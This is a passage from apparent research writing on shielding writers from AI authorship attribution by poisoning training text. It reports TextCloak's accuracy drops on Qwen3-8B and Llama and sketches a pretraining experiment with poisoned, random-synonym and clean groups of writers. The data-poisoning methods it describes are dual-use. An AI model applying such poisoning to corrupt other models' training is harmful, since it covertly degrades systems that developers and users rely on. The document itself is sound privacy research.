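TextCloak trains a surrogate on each candidate and measures the damage, which is much closer to the poisoner's real aim than *UPTON*'s objective. However, a single training step only roughly imitates full fine-tuning.

Qwen3-8B, an open model, averaged 69.4% across six datasets after fine-tuning on clean text and 51.7% after fine-tuning on the rewritten text. The drop ranged from 4.0 points on competition mathematics to 54.2 on school science questions. RegText and the word search from *Make Text Unlearnable* lowered the average by less than 2 points, but both were designed for classification.

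The test on Qwen3-8B favoured TextCloak because that model was also its surrogate. Other models lost accuracy too, though not always because of TextCloak's careful rewriting. On the science questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 59.7% after training on TextCloak's versions and 51.2% after training on questions with five random tokens added at the end.

TextCloak also lowered scores when its rewritten text was mixed with clean data. When only 20% of 1,000 fine-tuning examples were rewritten and the rest were clean questions from a similar dataset, the model scored 40.8% on the science questions, compared with 91.2% with no rewritten text. If the same held for authorship, a platform could protect writers who had already published a good deal elsewhere. But pretraining uses far more data. An archive of 10,000 articles of 885 words each would make up less than 0.001% of Dolma, which holds 2.6 trillion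 tokens.

TextCloak has no target author either, and it rewards any drop in task performance. To adapt it to authorship, step 2 would have to measure how badly the surrogate identifies who wrote clean, unsigned texts. The rewriting might then produce author swaps without being designed to, or some other pattern that works better.

### An experiment on pretraining

Testing whether poisoned posts make writers harder to identify would require control over a model's training data. A research team could take an open model whose training data are known and collect posts that several hundred people wrote after the model's cutoff. It would give each person an invented name that does not appear in the original training data, then randomly assign the writers to three groups. The first group's posts would be left unchanged, the second group's would get class-wide poisoning with targets from within the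 group, and the third group's would get the same number of random synonyms.

The team would then mix all the posts into a large amount of ordinary text, continue the model's pretraining on the mixture, and ask it to name the authors of new, unaltered texts with the prompt of Desai and colleagues. If a_clean and a_poisoned are the model's accuracies for the first two groups, the protection is

1 − a_poisoned / a_clean.

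A value of 0 means poisoning made no difference, and 1 means the model never identified a poisoned writer. The third group would show how much of the effect came from odd synonyms alone. With one test text per writer, about 170 writers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the identification rate from 50% to 35% at the usual 5% significance level.

The test is informative only if the model can identify the writers in the first group, and getting it to do so may be the main obstacle. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash identified very few ICML reviewers, and a small research model would probably do worse. The team might need hundreds of posts per writer, or help from a company with a stronger model. Further runs could leave some of each poisoned writer's posts clean to find the share of clean posts at which protection disappears. They could also use test texts on new subjects to separate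 style from topic.

A test that requires no training could address a different threat, in which an attributor puts signed posts into a model's prompt as writing samples or lets the model find them on the web. The test would compare the model's attributions when it uses clean samples and when it uses altered ones. This would show whether poisoning misleads a model that reads the posts directly, but not what a model learns from them in pretraining.
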